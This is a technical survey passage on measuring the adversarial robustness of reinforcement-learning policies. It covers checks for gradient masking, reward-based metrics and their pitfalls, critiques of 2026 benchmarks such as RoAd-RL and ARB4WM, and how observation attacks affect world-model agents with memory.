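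Reinforcement learning may itself encourage masking. In *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, Zou, Singelée and colleagues (2026) trained image classifiers by rewarding them for choosing the correct label. Under PGD with 250 gradient steps, a network trained this way kept 56 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, while a conventionally trained network kept 5 per cent. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions for the conventional network but often conflicted for the reward-trained one.

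Most of this advantage disappeared under other attacks. Perturbations computed on the conventional network reduced the reward-trained network's accuracy to 8 per cent, so PGD had missed harmful perturbations. These networks made one decision per image and chose at random half the time during training, so policies for games or robots may behave differently. Even so, a tester cannot assume that a policy has useful gradients just because nobody designed it to hide them.

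### Checks for a failed attack

The usual checks come from image classification. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these completely and one partially. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a checklist based on such failures, but warns that an ineffective defence could still pass every item.

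#### More gradient steps

If the search has converged, doubling the number of gradient steps should not reduce the reward further. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar check on Atari, comparing 10 steps with 50. The tester should also vary the step size, since adding steps under the ε/K rule does not lengthen the path.

#### Restarts

Restarting an attack from a new point can find harmful perturbations within the budget that extra steps from the original point may miss. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starts per image and found very similar final losses, which suggests that a few restarts are often enough.

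An attack may still be weak even if adding steps barely changes the result. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019), raising the attack to 100 steps lowered a classifier's accuracy only from 57.4 to 57.2 per cent. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9 per cent on a subset of 1,000 images. Running that attack at each of an episode's 1,000 time steps would take 100 million gradient computations, so someone testing a policy would have to run it on a sample of saved observations instead.

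#### A larger budget

An attacker with an unlimited budget can replace every image with the same grey square, so a classifier's accuracy should fall to chance or below. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), one network kept 16 per cent accuracy under an iterative attack with the largest possible pixel budget, though a working attack should have reduced it to zero.

Even a successful attack may not reduce a policy's reward to zero, because some tasks reward a policy that ignores its observations. In Freeway, for example, a chicken that always moves up can score. For a reference point, the tester can measure the policy's reward when it sees the same blank observation at every time step. With an unlimited budget, a working attack should reduce the reward at least that far. If the reward levels off well above that point as the budget grows, the attack has probably failed.

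#### A gradient-free attack

An attacker can make random changes to an observation and keep those that raise the loss, without using gradients. This search has less information than PGD, so it should normally do worse. If it finds higher losses within the same budget, the gradients are probably misleading.

The two attacks must have the same objective for this comparison, which rules out a learned adversary because it also plans ahead. Carlini and colleagues warn that existing gradient-free attacks work poorly against randomised models. If the policy is stochastic, the tester can avoid random draws by comparing losses computed from the action probabilities or the mean action.

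A different gradient method can also help distinguish a weak attack from a robust policy. In *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, Korkmaz (2021) searched for the smallest perturbation that would change an Atari policy's action. The search found perturbations below 1/255 that changed the actions of policies trained with a variant of SA-DQN, a method that had performed well against PGD. Korkmaz does not report how much these changes reduced reward. The results also do not contradict Zhang and colleagues' proofs, which cover only the particular networks and observations checked.

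#### Random noise

A gradient attack should do more damage than random noise of the same size. If it doesn't, the gradient isn't making the attack any stronger. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* tests perturbations in random directions as a baseline alongside two gradient attacks on a HalfCheetah policy.

For a fair comparison, the noise must change the measurements as much as FGSM does. Noise drawn uniformly from −ε to ε changes each measurement by only ε/2 on average, while FGSM normally changes each one by ε. Moving each measurement up or down by the full ε at random makes the changes equal in size. If FGSM then does no more damage than the noise, its effect comes from the size of the change rather than the direction of the gradient.

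#### Transfer from another policy

Perturbations can be computed on a second policy for the same task and then applied to the first, which avoids using the first policy's gradients. A white-box attack should normally do more damage than a transferred one, so the reverse result is strong evidence of gradient masking. Zou and colleagues exposed the weakness in their reward-trained classifier this way.

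### Five random starts in a path-finding test

*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (Ahmed, 2026) applies the restart check to policies that guide four agents across a small grid with obstacles. The agents all use the same network, but each sees only the 5-by-5 area around it. The success rate is the share of agents that reach their goals within 64 time steps.

The test compared plain PPO with two robust versions. Adv-PPO trains on attacked observations and penalises changes in the action probabilities. Adv-PPO+MACER also trains the policy to keep its preferred action under random noise. The original PGD attack took ten gradient steps of 2ε/10 from one random start. Ahmed then repeated the attack from five random starts and kept the lowest success rate, shown here over 30 episodes.

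| Policy | ε = 0.20 | ε = 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 72.5% | 42.5% |
| Adv-PPO | 79.2% | 68.3% |
| Adv-PPO+MACER | 82.5% | 75.8% |

These rates are 3 to 8 percentage points lower than with one start, and the ranking is the same. The advantage over plain PPO is clear at ε = 0.30. At ε = 0.20, the two robust policies differ by four agents out of 120, which could easily be due to chance.

Chance may also explain much of the extra drop. If the agents' results were independent, a success rate of about 75 per cent would have a standard error of 4 points, and the lowest of five equally strong attacks would be about 4.6 points below their average. The actual gap could be smaller because the attacks used the same maps, or larger because agents can block one another.

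Keeping the worst of five complete runs is also a weaker test than keeping the best perturbation at every observation. If each random start has a 30 per cent chance of finding a harmful perturbation, keeping the best of five starts at each observation raises that chance to 83 per cent. In each complete run, the attacker still succeeds on only about 30 per cent of observations, and choosing the worst run barely changes that.

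The discrepancy between PGD and FGSM is much larger. Ahmed reports that a single FGSM step at ε = 0.20 reduced plain PPO's success rate from 95.8 to 2.5 per cent. Under FGSM, 3 of 120 agents reached their goals, compared with 87 in the worst of the five PGD runs at the same budget. The restart check therefore missed the biggest weakness in the PGD test. Ahmed acknowledges that stronger attacks might lower the results.

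PGD's steps were long enough to cover the whole budget, so short steps do not explain the result. Masked gradients could explain it, but PGD's random starts may also have helped the agents. When an agent is blocked and nothing around it changes, FGSM computes the same perturbation again, and the agent may repeat the same wrong move until time runs out. PGD starts from a different random point each time, so it may cause a different wrong move that frees the agent. PGD could then reach a higher loss than FGSM on every observation even though more agents got through. Comparing the two attacks' losses on saved observations would show whether PGD had optimised poorly, and running PGD from a fixed start would show whether the randomness had helped the agents.

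## A 2026 benchmark and the metrics it reports

An attack produces many episode rewards, which a tester has to summarize before comparing policies. *RoAd-RL*, published in June 2026, summarizes 115,200 episodes in a table of scores. Some of the best scores probably come from a policy that performed poorly even without an attack, or from one that ignores its observations.

### Six policies and 192 configurations

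The benchmark uses two environments. The policy lands a spacecraft using eight measurements in LunarLander and drives a car through traffic using 25 measurements in Highway. For each environment, *RoAd-RL* trains one policy with DQN, one with PPO and one with soft actor-critic (SAC), which trains a stochastic policy alongside a critic that rates actions. On LunarLander, DQN and PPO choose among discrete actions, such as which engine to fire, while SAC sets continuous levels of thrust.

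The benchmark tests each of the six policies under four attack conditions: no attack, FGSM, PGD and the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which changes only the two most influential measurements at each iteration. Combining these with eight defence conditions, including no defence, gives 6 × 4 × 8 = 192 configurations.

The budgets are 0, 0.005, 0.01, 0.025 and 0.05. At each budget, the policy plays 40 episodes with each of three random seeds, which makes 120 episodes per budget and 600 per configuration. The seeds affect only the episodes, not the training, so every score comes from a single trained network.

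### Retained fraction, reward drop and area under the curve

Let R(ε) be the average reward per episode under attack at budget ε, so that R(0) is the clean reward. The retained fraction is then R(ε)/R(0), and the reward drop is the share lost:

reward drop = [R(0) − R(ε)] / R(0) = 1 − retained fraction

Suppose a LunarLander policy averages 250 points without an attack and 240, 220, 150 and 50 points at the four nonzero attack budgets. At ε = 0.05, its retained fraction is 50/250 = 0.20 and its reward drop is 0.80.

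Papers define the drop in slightly different ways. Li and colleagues give it a minus sign and use the strongest of six attacks, so a plain PPO policy that fell from 3,081 points to 79 scores −0.974. *WMAttack* (2026) divides the drop by |R(0)| + 1, which keeps the result finite when the clean reward is zero. The extra 1 hardly matters for a clean reward of 3,081, but when the reward is a success rate between 0 and 1, a policy that goes from always succeeding to never succeeding has a drop of only 0.5.

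Both metrics describe a single budget. The area under the reward-budget curve covers a range of budgets:

A = Σ ½ [R(εₖ) + R(εₖ₊₁)] · (εₖ₊₁ − εₖ)

normalised area = A / [(largest ε − smallest ε) · R(0)]

The first formula adds up the areas under straight lines joining neighbouring points on the curve. For the LunarLander example, A = 1.225 + 1.150 + 2.775 + 2.500 = 7.65. Dividing by 0.05 × 250 gives 0.612, so the policy kept about 61 per cent of its clean reward on average over the range.

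*RoAd-RL* reports a normalised area for each configuration. Its budgets are unevenly spaced, so the formula above weights their rewards unequally. The reward at 0.025 has 40 per cent of the weight, the reward at 0.05 has 25 per cent and the clean reward has 5 per cent. The score also depends on the range of budgets, and the same policy would have scored 0.824 if the tester in the example had stopped at 0.025.

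### The worst episodes

Two policies can have the same average score even if one occasionally does far worse than the other. Suppose a policy plays 100 episodes under attack and earns 200 points in 95 of them. In the other five, it earns 100, 50, 0, −50 and −200. Its average is 189, the same as for a policy that earns 189 every time.

Two metrics describe the bad episodes. Sort the N rewards from lowest to highest as R₁, R₂ and so on, and let k = αN be the number of episodes in the lowest share α. Then

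worst-percentile reward = Rₖ

conditional value at risk (CVaR) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ) / k

With α = 0.05 and 100 episodes, k is 5. The worst-percentile reward, also called the value at risk, is 100 points. The CVaR is (−200 − 50 + 0 + 50 + 100)/5 = −20. If the four worst episodes had earned even lower rewards, the CVaR would be lower, but the worst-percentile reward would still be 100.

These metrics need many episodes. With 120 episodes, the CVaR averages six episodes at α = 0.05 and about one at α = 0.01. Andam and colleagues report the lowest reward and the CVaR at both levels from 1,000 episodes, so even their CVaR at α = 0.01 averages ten episodes.

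A low percentile under one attack is not the worst-case reward. *Adversarial Diffusion for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the CVaR equals the average reward under the worst permitted reweighting of the episodes. At α = 0.05, the reweighting can make any kind of episode up to 20 times as likely, but it cannot add episodes that never happen under the tested attack. A stronger attack on the observations could cause such episodes.

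### Changed actions and unsafe episodes

The attack success rate usually means the share of decisions that the attack changes:

success rate = (time steps at which the action changes) / (time steps attacked)

If an attack changes 30 actions in 1,000 time steps, its success rate is 3 per cent. This rate cannot replace the reward as a metric, because a changed action may do no harm.

With continuous actions, almost every perturbation changes the action slightly, so the tester needs a threshold. *WMAttack* adds up the changes in all parts of the action and counts a success when the total exceeds a constant κ. If an attack shifts each of a robot's eight joint forces by 0.02, the total is 0.16, so the success rate is 100 per cent with κ = 0.1 and zero with κ = 0.2.

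Some papers count episodes instead. If a policy completes 90 of 100 episodes without an attack, and the attack makes it fail 36 of those 90, the attack's success rate is 40 per cent. A reader needs to know which definition a paper uses.

An episode's total violations can mislead when an attack ends episodes early. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) measures the cost of safety violations and gives this as a reason to report violations per time step as well. Suppose a robot normally runs for 1,000 time steps and commits 20 violations. Under attack, it commits 10 violations in 100 steps and then falls over. The total halves, but the rate rises from 2 to 10 violations per 100 steps. The paper also reports how often episodes end early, which would reveal the falls.

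### Reading the LunarLander and Highway scores

The table gives the normalised area for each policy without a defence. A score of 1 means the policy earned as much on average as it did without an attack.

| Policy | FGSM | PGD | JSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LunarLander, DQN | 0.793 | 0.848 | 0.920 |
| LunarLander, PPO | 1.282 | 1.428 | 1.471 |
| LunarLander, SAC | 0.967 | 0.590 | 0.802 |
| Highway, DQN | 0.969 | 0.989 | 1.001 |
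| Highway, PPO | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Highway, SAC | 1.002 | 1.004 | 1.003 |

#### SAC on LunarLander

The policy's score of 0.590 under PGD is good evidence that it is fragile, because a stronger attack could only lower the score. FGSM alone would have given 0.967 and made the policy look almost unaffected.

Policies that lose reward at different budgets can get the same score. A policy that kept 57 per cent of its reward at every budget above zero would score about 0.59, and so would one that kept all of its reward at budgets up to 0.01, 60 per cent at 0.025 and none at 0.05. Only the second policy would be safe for a spacecraft whose sensor errors stay below 0.01.

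#### DQN on LunarLander

FGSM lowered the score to 0.793, while PGD, with ten steps of ε/10, lowered it only to 0.848. *RoAd-RL* suggests that one gradient step is enough to push an observation into a region where the policy acts differently. That could explain why FGSM works, but not why ten steps do less damage, which may mean the search was run poorly. Until someone checks the losses, 0.848 is weak evidence about the policy's robustness, and 0.793 is the better estimate.

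The results table gives no measure of variation. If individual episode rewards had a standard deviation of 100 points, the standard error of the difference between the two scores would be about 0.025. The gap of 0.055 would then probably be real.

#### PPO on LunarLander

A score above 1 means that the policy earned more reward under attack than without one. *RoAd-RL* warns against reading this as robustness. The policy that scored 1.428 was weak, small perturbations happened to help it, and its reward collapsed at larger budgets. The score is an average across budgets, and the gains at small budgets outweighed the collapse at larger ones.

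The PPO policy's clean reward was probably close to zero. With a defence that clips unusual measurements, the policy scored about −16.6. If its clean reward had been 122.5, its best average during training, it would have averaged about −2,000 points with this defence. The DQN and SAC policies scored −0.45 and −0.86 with the same defence, or roughly −120 and −250 points if their clean rewards matched their training peaks. If PPO's average was in that range, its clean reward was only 7 to 15 points. With a clean reward of 10, a gain of about four points would produce a score of 1.428.

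#### PPO on Highway

This policy scored exactly 1.000 for all 21 combinations of three attacks and seven defence conditions in the published table. Some of the defences distort observations severely. One defence, which tries to detect attacks and replaces suspicious observations with earlier ones, cut the SAC policy's Highway score to about 0.16 but had no effect on PPO.

The most likely explanation is that the PPO policy takes the same action whatever it observes. *RoAd-RL* reuses the same episode seeds, so the same actions would meet the same traffic and earn the same reward. A fault in the evaluation software, such as a failure to pass on the altered observations, would also produce a row of ones. Giving the policy a blank observation at every time step and recording its actions would help distinguish the two explanations. Neither explanation would mean that the policy had learned to resist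 attacks.

#### Two different norms

*RoAd-RL* limits perturbations in the maximum norm for discrete actions and in the Euclidean norm for continuous ones. At ε = 0.05, an attacker of a discrete-action LunarLander policy can change each of the eight measurements by 0.05, which gives a perturbation of Euclidean length 0.05 × √8 ≈ 0.14. An attacker of SAC, which has continuous actions, is limited to a length of 0.05. On Highway, with 25 measurements, the discrete attacker's longest perturbation is five times as long as SAC's.

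The Euclidean limit used for SAC allows only some of the perturbations that the maximum-norm limit used for DQN allows. SAC therefore faced a more restricted attacker, so the choice of norm cannot explain why it scored lower than DQN on LunarLander. The norm may help explain why attacks did not harm SAC on Highway. The *RoAd-RL* software supports both norms for FGSM and PGD, so a tester could repeat the comparison with the same limit for every policy.

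### Three faults of ratios

The retained fraction, the relative drop and *RoAd-RL*'s normalised area all divide by the policy's own clean reward. This causes three problems.

#### Negative rewards

Ratios depend on where zero falls on the reward scale, as the Pong and Reacher results showed, so moving zero can change how policies rank. Suppose an attack lowers one policy's Pong score from 20 to 8 and another's from 5 to 1. The first keeps 40 per cent of its score and the second 20 per cent. Adding 21 to every score changes nothing about the games but reverses the ranking, because the first policy now goes from 41 to 29 and keeps 71 per cent, while the second goes from 26 to 22 and keeps 85 per cent.

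Walker2d shows the same problem as Reacher, where damage raises the ratio. Zhang and colleagues trained one Walker2d policy entirely under attack. It earned −113 points without an attack and −114.5 under the strongest attack, so its retained fraction was 101 per cent.

#### Useless policies

Ranking policies by the fraction of reward they retain under attack can favour one that earns almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues also trained a Hopper policy entirely under attack, and the resulting robot can barely take a step. It averaged 6.1 points without an attack and 3.6 under the strongest one, so it retained 59 per cent. SA-PPO retained only 40 per cent, but it earned 3,523 points without an attack and 1,403 under attack.

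#### Reversed rankings

Ratios can also mislead when both policies are good. In the 2021 experiments of Zhang and colleagues on HalfCheetah, SA-PPO's reward fell from 3,632 to 3,028, so it kept 83 per cent. A version of ATLA with memory and SA-PPO's penalty kept only 78 per cent, as its reward fell from 6,157 to 4,806, but it still earned 1,778 points more than SA-PPO under the same budget.

Reporting the loss in points has the same problem, because SA-PPO also lost fewer points, 604 against 1,351. The attacked reward shows which policy did better.

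### Dividing by a fixed constant

One alternative is to divide every policy's reward by the same number. *ARB4WM* (Zhang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) does this in a benchmark of four agents that plan with a learned model of their environment. It divides the average reward over the budgets by 1,000 on tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated control problems, and by 1 on a set of robot-arm tasks scored by success rate.

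Two of their agents, Dreamer and Dreamer-Pro, earn 943 and 859 points on the control tasks without an attack. If both averaged 600 points over the range of attack budgets, dividing by 1,000 would give each a score of 0.600. Dividing by each agent's own clean reward would give 0.636 for Dreamer and 0.698 for Dreamer-Pro, so Dreamer-Pro would seem more robust only because it earns less without an attack.

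Dividing by a fixed constant also has a drawback. Dreamer-Pro would score 0.859 even if attacks did no damage, and a reader could not tell from the score alone whether the agent was unharmed or was a stronger agent that had lost some of its reward. The score measures how well an agent performs under attack, including any weakness it had before the attack. To measure how much the agent loses, its reward under attack has to be divided by its own clean reward. Someone choosing between policies for use under attack needs the score based on the constant, while someone studying what attacks do needs both.

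A constant fixes the HalfCheetah ranking. Taking plain PPO's clean reward of 7,117 as the divisor gives 0.43 for SA-PPO and 0.68 for ATLA. It does not fix the problem with negative rewards, which needs a lower reference point as well:

score = (attacked reward − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

For Pong, the natural lower and upper references are −21 and 21. RADIAL-DQN's 4.9 points at ε = 5/255 become a normalized score of (4.9 + 21)/42 = 0.62. Adding a constant to every reward leaves this score unchanged. For robots, the lower reference could be the reward of a policy that receives blank observations. The upper reference is more arbitrary because a running robot has no natural maximum score.

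Zhang, Tan and colleagues also average their scores over single-step and multi-step attacks. Including a weak attack in the average can obscure the damage from a strong one. For SAC on LunarLander, the mean of *RoAd-RL*'s FGSM and PGD scores is 0.78, although PGD alone lowered the score to 0.59.

The divisor affects measurements of defences in the same way. *RoAd-RL* averaged recent observations to protect the SAC policy, which raised its PGD score from 0.590 to 0.752. *RoAd-RL* reports this as a recovery of about 27 per cent, measured relative to 0.590. Zhang, Tan and colleagues instead divide the improvement by the reward lost to the attack. By that measure, the defence recovered 0.162/0.410, or 40 per cent. *RoAd-RL*'s attack function receives the policy but not the defence, so an adaptive attack might remove some of this gain.

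### How much reward any policy could keep

None of these metrics accounts for how much of its clean reward the best possible policy could keep under attack. Keeping half is a poor result if another policy could keep 90 per cent, but a good one if no policy could keep more than 55 per cent.

Zhang and colleagues' three-state environment from 2020 is small enough to calculate the effect of an attack exactly. Action 1 stays in the current state, and action 2 moves to the next state in a circle. Moving earns 1 point in the first state, and staying earns 1 point in the second or third. The attacker can make any state look like any other. With a discount factor of 0.99, the policy that is best without an attack earns 100 points when there is no attack and 0 when there is one.

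A policy that picks each action with probability 0.5 still earns 50, more than the roughly 33 earned by a policy that always moves. A policy that always stays earns 100 from the second or third state but 0 from the first. Zhang and colleagues use this example to prove that there may be no policy that is best from every state under attack.

From the first state, a policy that stays with probability 0.9, whatever it observes, earns about 61, which is more than the random policy earns. No policy without memory can do noticeably better from there, because the attacker can show it the same state at every time step. The random policy therefore earns half of the clean optimum but 82 per cent of what a policy without memory can earn under attack.

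The ceiling also depends on which kinds of policy are allowed. A policy designed to start in the first state and able to track time steps could earn the full 100 without using its observations, by moving once and then staying forever.

Larger tasks rarely allow such calculations. A proof can take their place, as it did for SA-DQN on Pong at ε = 1/255, where the policy kept all 21 points in the test episodes. Otherwise, the best attacked reward that any known policy has achieved at the same budget is only a rough guide, because a stronger attack may lower it, as PA-AD did for ATLA.

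*Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, published in January 2026, presents an attack that accounts for the limit on what any policy can achieve under it. In the paper's example, an agent can cope with badly corrupted observations in open country, where a wrong step does little harm. If the attacker corrupts them on a narrow bridge, crossing may be practically impossible for any policy, even after unlimited training. If there is also no other route, failure is weak evidence about the policy's robustness.

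The paper therefore limits an attack by what a policy adapted to it could still earn. For an action a in state s, an attack preserves a share α of the reward if

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_clean(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)]

Each Q is the future reward of the best policy for one of three conditions: this attack, the worst permitted attack, or no attack. Suppose the best achievable reward is 100 without an attack and 20 under the worst one. With α = 0.6, the attacker may use only perturbations under which a policy can still earn at least 20 + 0.6 × 80 = 68. This allows large perturbations in open country but only small ones on the bridge.

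The best policies are unknown in practice, so the method substitutes a slowly updated copy of the policy being trained. A critic estimates the reward that copy would receive at each perturbation size. At every time step, the method checks 40 sizes, each 25 per cent smaller than the last, and finds the largest that meets the condition. In a test on a fixed HalfCheetah policy, lower values of α led to larger perturbations and lower rewards, as intended.

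The method is meant to train policies, and it would have a weakness as a measurement. The copy may earn much less under attack than the best policy could, so its reward only estimates the highest reward possible. Distinguishing a bad policy from an attack budget too large for any policy to do well is still useful for measurement, because either can cause a low reward under attack.

### What a complete report should state

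A single score cannot answer all of these questions, so a complete report of a measurement should state:

- the task, the software version, the training method, the number of policies trained and how the tester chose the one reported;
- the norm, the budgets and the units of the observations, including any normalisation;
- each attack's objective, number of gradient steps, step size and restarts, and, for learned adversaries, how many the tester trained;
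- the clean reward and the attacked reward at every budget, under each attack separately, along with the lowest result;
- the number of episodes, the variation between them, the worst episodes, and how often episodes ended early;
- the reward of a policy that receives blank observations and the best attacked reward known for the task.

The rewards at separate budgets matter because policies can specialise in one perturbation size. In the experiments with reward-preserving attacks, policies trained at one size did well at that size but not at much smaller or larger ones.

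The 2021 result for ATLA on HalfCheetah comes close to this standard. Zhang and colleagues report both average rewards, with standard deviations of 852 without an attack and 603 under the strongest one, as well as the budget, the number of episodes and how they chose the policy and the attackers. Readers can calculate any of the usual ratios from these numbers, which they could not work out from a retained fraction of 78 per cent alone.

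Safety tests also need an upper confidence limit on the failure rate. If a policy has no failures in 120 episodes, its true failure rate could be as high as 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. *CORE-RL* (2026), published in October, runs 10,000 episodes per setting and reports this limit alongside the observed rate. Without noise, one of its PPO policies reached the goal in every episode but exceeded the safety limit in 10.6 per cent of them. With random noise in the observations, the share of episodes in which the policy missed the goal or exceeded the safety limit rose to 25.5 per cent at the lower noise level and 31.8 per cent at the higher one. The upper confidence limits were 26.5 and 32.9 per cent, far above the 5 per cent that *CORE-RL* allows for deployment. These confidence limits account for chance variation between episodes, but not for perturbations more harmful than random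 noise.

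## Agents with memory: attacks at different moments of an episode

Most of the policies measured so far choose each action from the current observation or a short stack of recent ones. A single camera image doesn't show how fast a robot's leg is moving or what has just gone out of view, so many agents that act from images also keep an internal state, a set of numbers they update at every time step. A false image can leave an error in this state that affects the agent's actions after the attack has stopped.

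*ARB4WM*, published in June 2026, tests four such agents: Dreamer, R2-Dreamer, Dreamer-InfoNCE and Dreamer-Pro. They share a basic structure but differ in how they learn to turn images into an internal state. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked them on ten robot-arm tasks, such as opening a window, and ten control tasks, such as walking or balancing a pole, and averaged the results over 20 runs.

### How an error outlasts the false image

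In the third version of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, describe, the internal state has two parts:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

zₜ drawn from q(z | hₜ, xₜ)

Here xₜ is the current image and aₜ₋₁ is the previous action. The memory h summarises the past, and z adds what the current image shows. The agent also predicts z from h alone, which lets it train on imagined episodes. When it acts, its policy network takes h and z as input and outputs action probabilities.

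A false image changes zₜ, and zₜ feeds into the next memory. Suppose one false image makes a robot's leg appear to swing forward faster than it does. The next image is genuine, but the agent combines it with a memory of a fast-moving leg, so it may prepare for a step that isn't coming.

In a simple model of how such errors build up, each false image adds 1 unit of error to the state, and each update keeps 90 per cent of the error already there. If the attacker alters every image, the error builds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 units. Altering every second image gives a peak of 5.3 units, and altering every fourth gives 2.9. If successive perturbations push in opposite directions, they largely cancel, and the error settles at about 0.5 units. After the attack stops, the error takes seven genuine images to fall below half.

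*Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models* (2026) measured how quickly an error decays in a small recurrent network by perturbing only its first input. One step later, the error in the state was 2.26 times the error that a fresh perturbation caused in a network without memory. The ratio fell to 1.01 after two steps and 0.02 after five. But the network had random weights and had not been trained to retain information, so a trained agent may keep errors for longer.

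The type of memory also affects how long a false image can influence an agent. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts R2-Dreamer's recurrent state with the fixed window of recent observations in another agent, TD-MPC2. A false image leaves a fixed window after a known number of time steps, but its effect on a recurrent state has no fixed time limit. *Adversarial Attacks Against World Models* (2026), from the same group as *ARB4WM*, presents an attack that uses the agent's memory to make a perturbation of one frame affect later decisions.

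### Five attack objectives

The attacker in *ARB4WM* knows the agent's weights but can change only the image. Each attack pursues one of five objectives:

- action distribution: maximise the KL divergence between the action probabilities for the true and false images, much as MAD does;
- action uncertainty: raise the entropy of the action probabilities, which makes the policy act more randomly;
- value estimate: lower the critic's prediction of future reward;
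- internal state: maximise the squared distance between the true and false versions of h and z;
- prediction agreement: maximise the KL divergence between the z that the agent infers from the image and the z that it predicted from memory.

The table gives the area under the reward-budget curve, divided by the fixed constants described earlier, for two of the agents. Lower scores mean more damage.

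| Attack | Robot arm: R2-Dreamer | Robot arm: Dreamer-InfoNCE | Control: R2-Dreamer | Control: Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.873 | 0.930 | 0.819 | 0.763 |
| Action distribution | 0.587 | 0.519 | 0.351 | 0.319 |
| Action uncertainty | 0.468 | 0.436 | 0.381 | 0.304 |
| Value estimate | 0.497 | 0.427 | 0.350 | 0.313 |
| Internal state | 0.597 | 0.571 | 0.391 | 0.354 |
| Prediction agreement | 0.651 | 0.656 | 0.421 | 0.382 |

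All five attacks did far more harm than noise did. Across the 80 pairs of agent and task, the value attack was the strongest in 32, the uncertainty attack in 28, the action-distribution attack in 12, and the other two in 4 each. A tester who used only the action-distribution (MAD-style) attack would have missed the lowest score in 68 of the 80 cases.

The two attacks designed for agents with memory did the least harm on average. One reason may be that they target only the current state. In Hafner and colleagues' equations, the current image does not affect the memory hₜ, so the attacker can alter only zₜ and cannot affect the memory until the next update. A large change in zₜ may also be in details that the policy ignores.

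*ARB4WM* begins each search at the true image, which may have weakened two of the attacks. If both versions of the agent share the same past, the action-distribution and internal-state objectives have zero gradient at that image, as MAD does, apart from the effect of random draws in the agent's state. The value and uncertainty objectives usually have a useful gradient from the first step.

### Why lowering the critic's estimate does damage

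The value attack's success is surprising because the critic takes no part in choosing actions. Hafner and colleagues write that the agent samples its actions from the policy network "without lookahead". Zhang, Tan and colleagues note that the critic guides the policy's learning, but the weights are frozen during the test, so the critic's role in training cannot explain the damage.

A more likely explanation is that the critic and the policy take the same internal state as input. To lower the critic's estimate, the attacker has to move that state towards one that the critic associates with failure. Suppose a robot is walking upright and the false image produces a state typical of falling to the left. The critic's estimate drops, and the policy throws the robot's weight to the right, which makes it fall.

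The earlier critic attack on PPO left a Walker2d policy with 99 per cent of its reward. PPO's critic is often a separate network, so a perturbation can lower its value estimate without much effect on the information the policy uses. Even when the critic and policy share a state, the policy's response to an apparent danger may be harmless, as in the example of the car that steers away from an imaginary cliff.

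Attacking a network that reads the same state as the policy may do little harm. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *CIVA*, attacked a Dreamer agent on a walking task with a budget of 24/255. Lowering the critic's estimate cut the agent's average reward from 952 to 704, but attacking the network that predicts the next reward, which reads the same state, only cut it to 906. Making a state look bad for one time step apparently does less harm than making it look bad for the rest of the episode.

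### One gradient step or ten

Zhang, Tan and colleagues ran every attack with one gradient step of size ε and with ten steps of size ε/10. They report that the ten-step attacks did more damage, but their tables average the two results, so the scores above probably overstate how well the agents withstand ten-step attacks.

Even the ten-step attack does not account for how errors in the agent's memory state will combine over several images, so the agent's scores under this attack may also be well above the worst case.

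### Early, late and occasional attacks

To study timing, Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked only some of the frames on four control tasks, with budgets of up to 0.12. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is about 31 brightness levels, compared with one in most of the Atari tests. The table shows scores averaged over the five attacks.

| Frames attacked | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
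| All | 0.515 | 0.440 |
| First half | 0.712 | 0.637 |
| Second half | 0.782 | 0.765 |
| Every second frame | 0.740 | 0.694 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.934 | 0.900 |
| Every sixth frame | 0.953 | 0.928 |

Attacking the first half of an episode did more harm than attacking the second, although both attacks covered the same number of frames. The prediction-agreement attack showed the same pattern for all four agents. Zhang, Tan and colleagues conclude that early errors stay in the agent's internal state and affect later decisions.

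The effects of an attack can also persist through the robot's physical state. A robot that falls over during the attack has to get up afterwards, even if its internal state has already recovered. A robot whose policy has no memory would also have to get up.

The scores also do not separate the reward agents lost during the attack from the reward they lost after it ended. R2-Dreamer scored 0.962 with random noise on every sixth frame, which is probably close to its clean score on these tasks. Its score under the first-half attack was 0.25 lower. The control tasks give at most 1 point per time step, so an attack can remove up to half of the maximum reward during the first half of an episode, and the whole 0.25 could have been lost before the attack stopped.

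There is also no sign in the figures that damage from the first half made the second half of the attack much worse. The first-half attack reduced R2-Dreamer's performance by 0.25 and the second-half attack reduced it by 0.18, a total of 0.43, while the attack on all frames reduced it by 0.45. For Dreamer-InfoNCE, measured in the same way, the reductions from the two halves added up to 0.51, the same as the reduction from the full attack.

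A tester could isolate the effect of memory by showing false images to one copy of the agent while an unattacked copy controls the robot. When the false images stop, the first copy takes over. The robot is then in a good position, so any reward it loses must come from the error in the first copy's internal state.

A quick response is valuable when an attack does lasting damage. *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026) tested robots that follow written instructions and see a harmful patch in their camera images. On one set of tasks, a correction trained on attacked images gave a success rate of 48.7 per cent when it began after one short block of actions and 21.8 per cent when it began after five. On an easier set, the same delay lowered the rate from 85.7 to 45.2 per cent. The patch stayed in view throughout, so these figures measure the effect of responding late to an ongoing attack, not recovery after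 an attack ends.

Damage fell sharply as attacks became less frequent. Attacking every second frame did about 0.22 of damage to R2-Dreamer. If damage were proportional to the number of attacked frames, attacking every fourth frame would have done 0.11, but it did only 0.03. Three unattacked frames in a row may be enough to correct the agent's internal state. The robot's momentum could also limit the damage, since one wrong force in four may barely move a heavy limb.

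### Perturbations that keep pushing the same way

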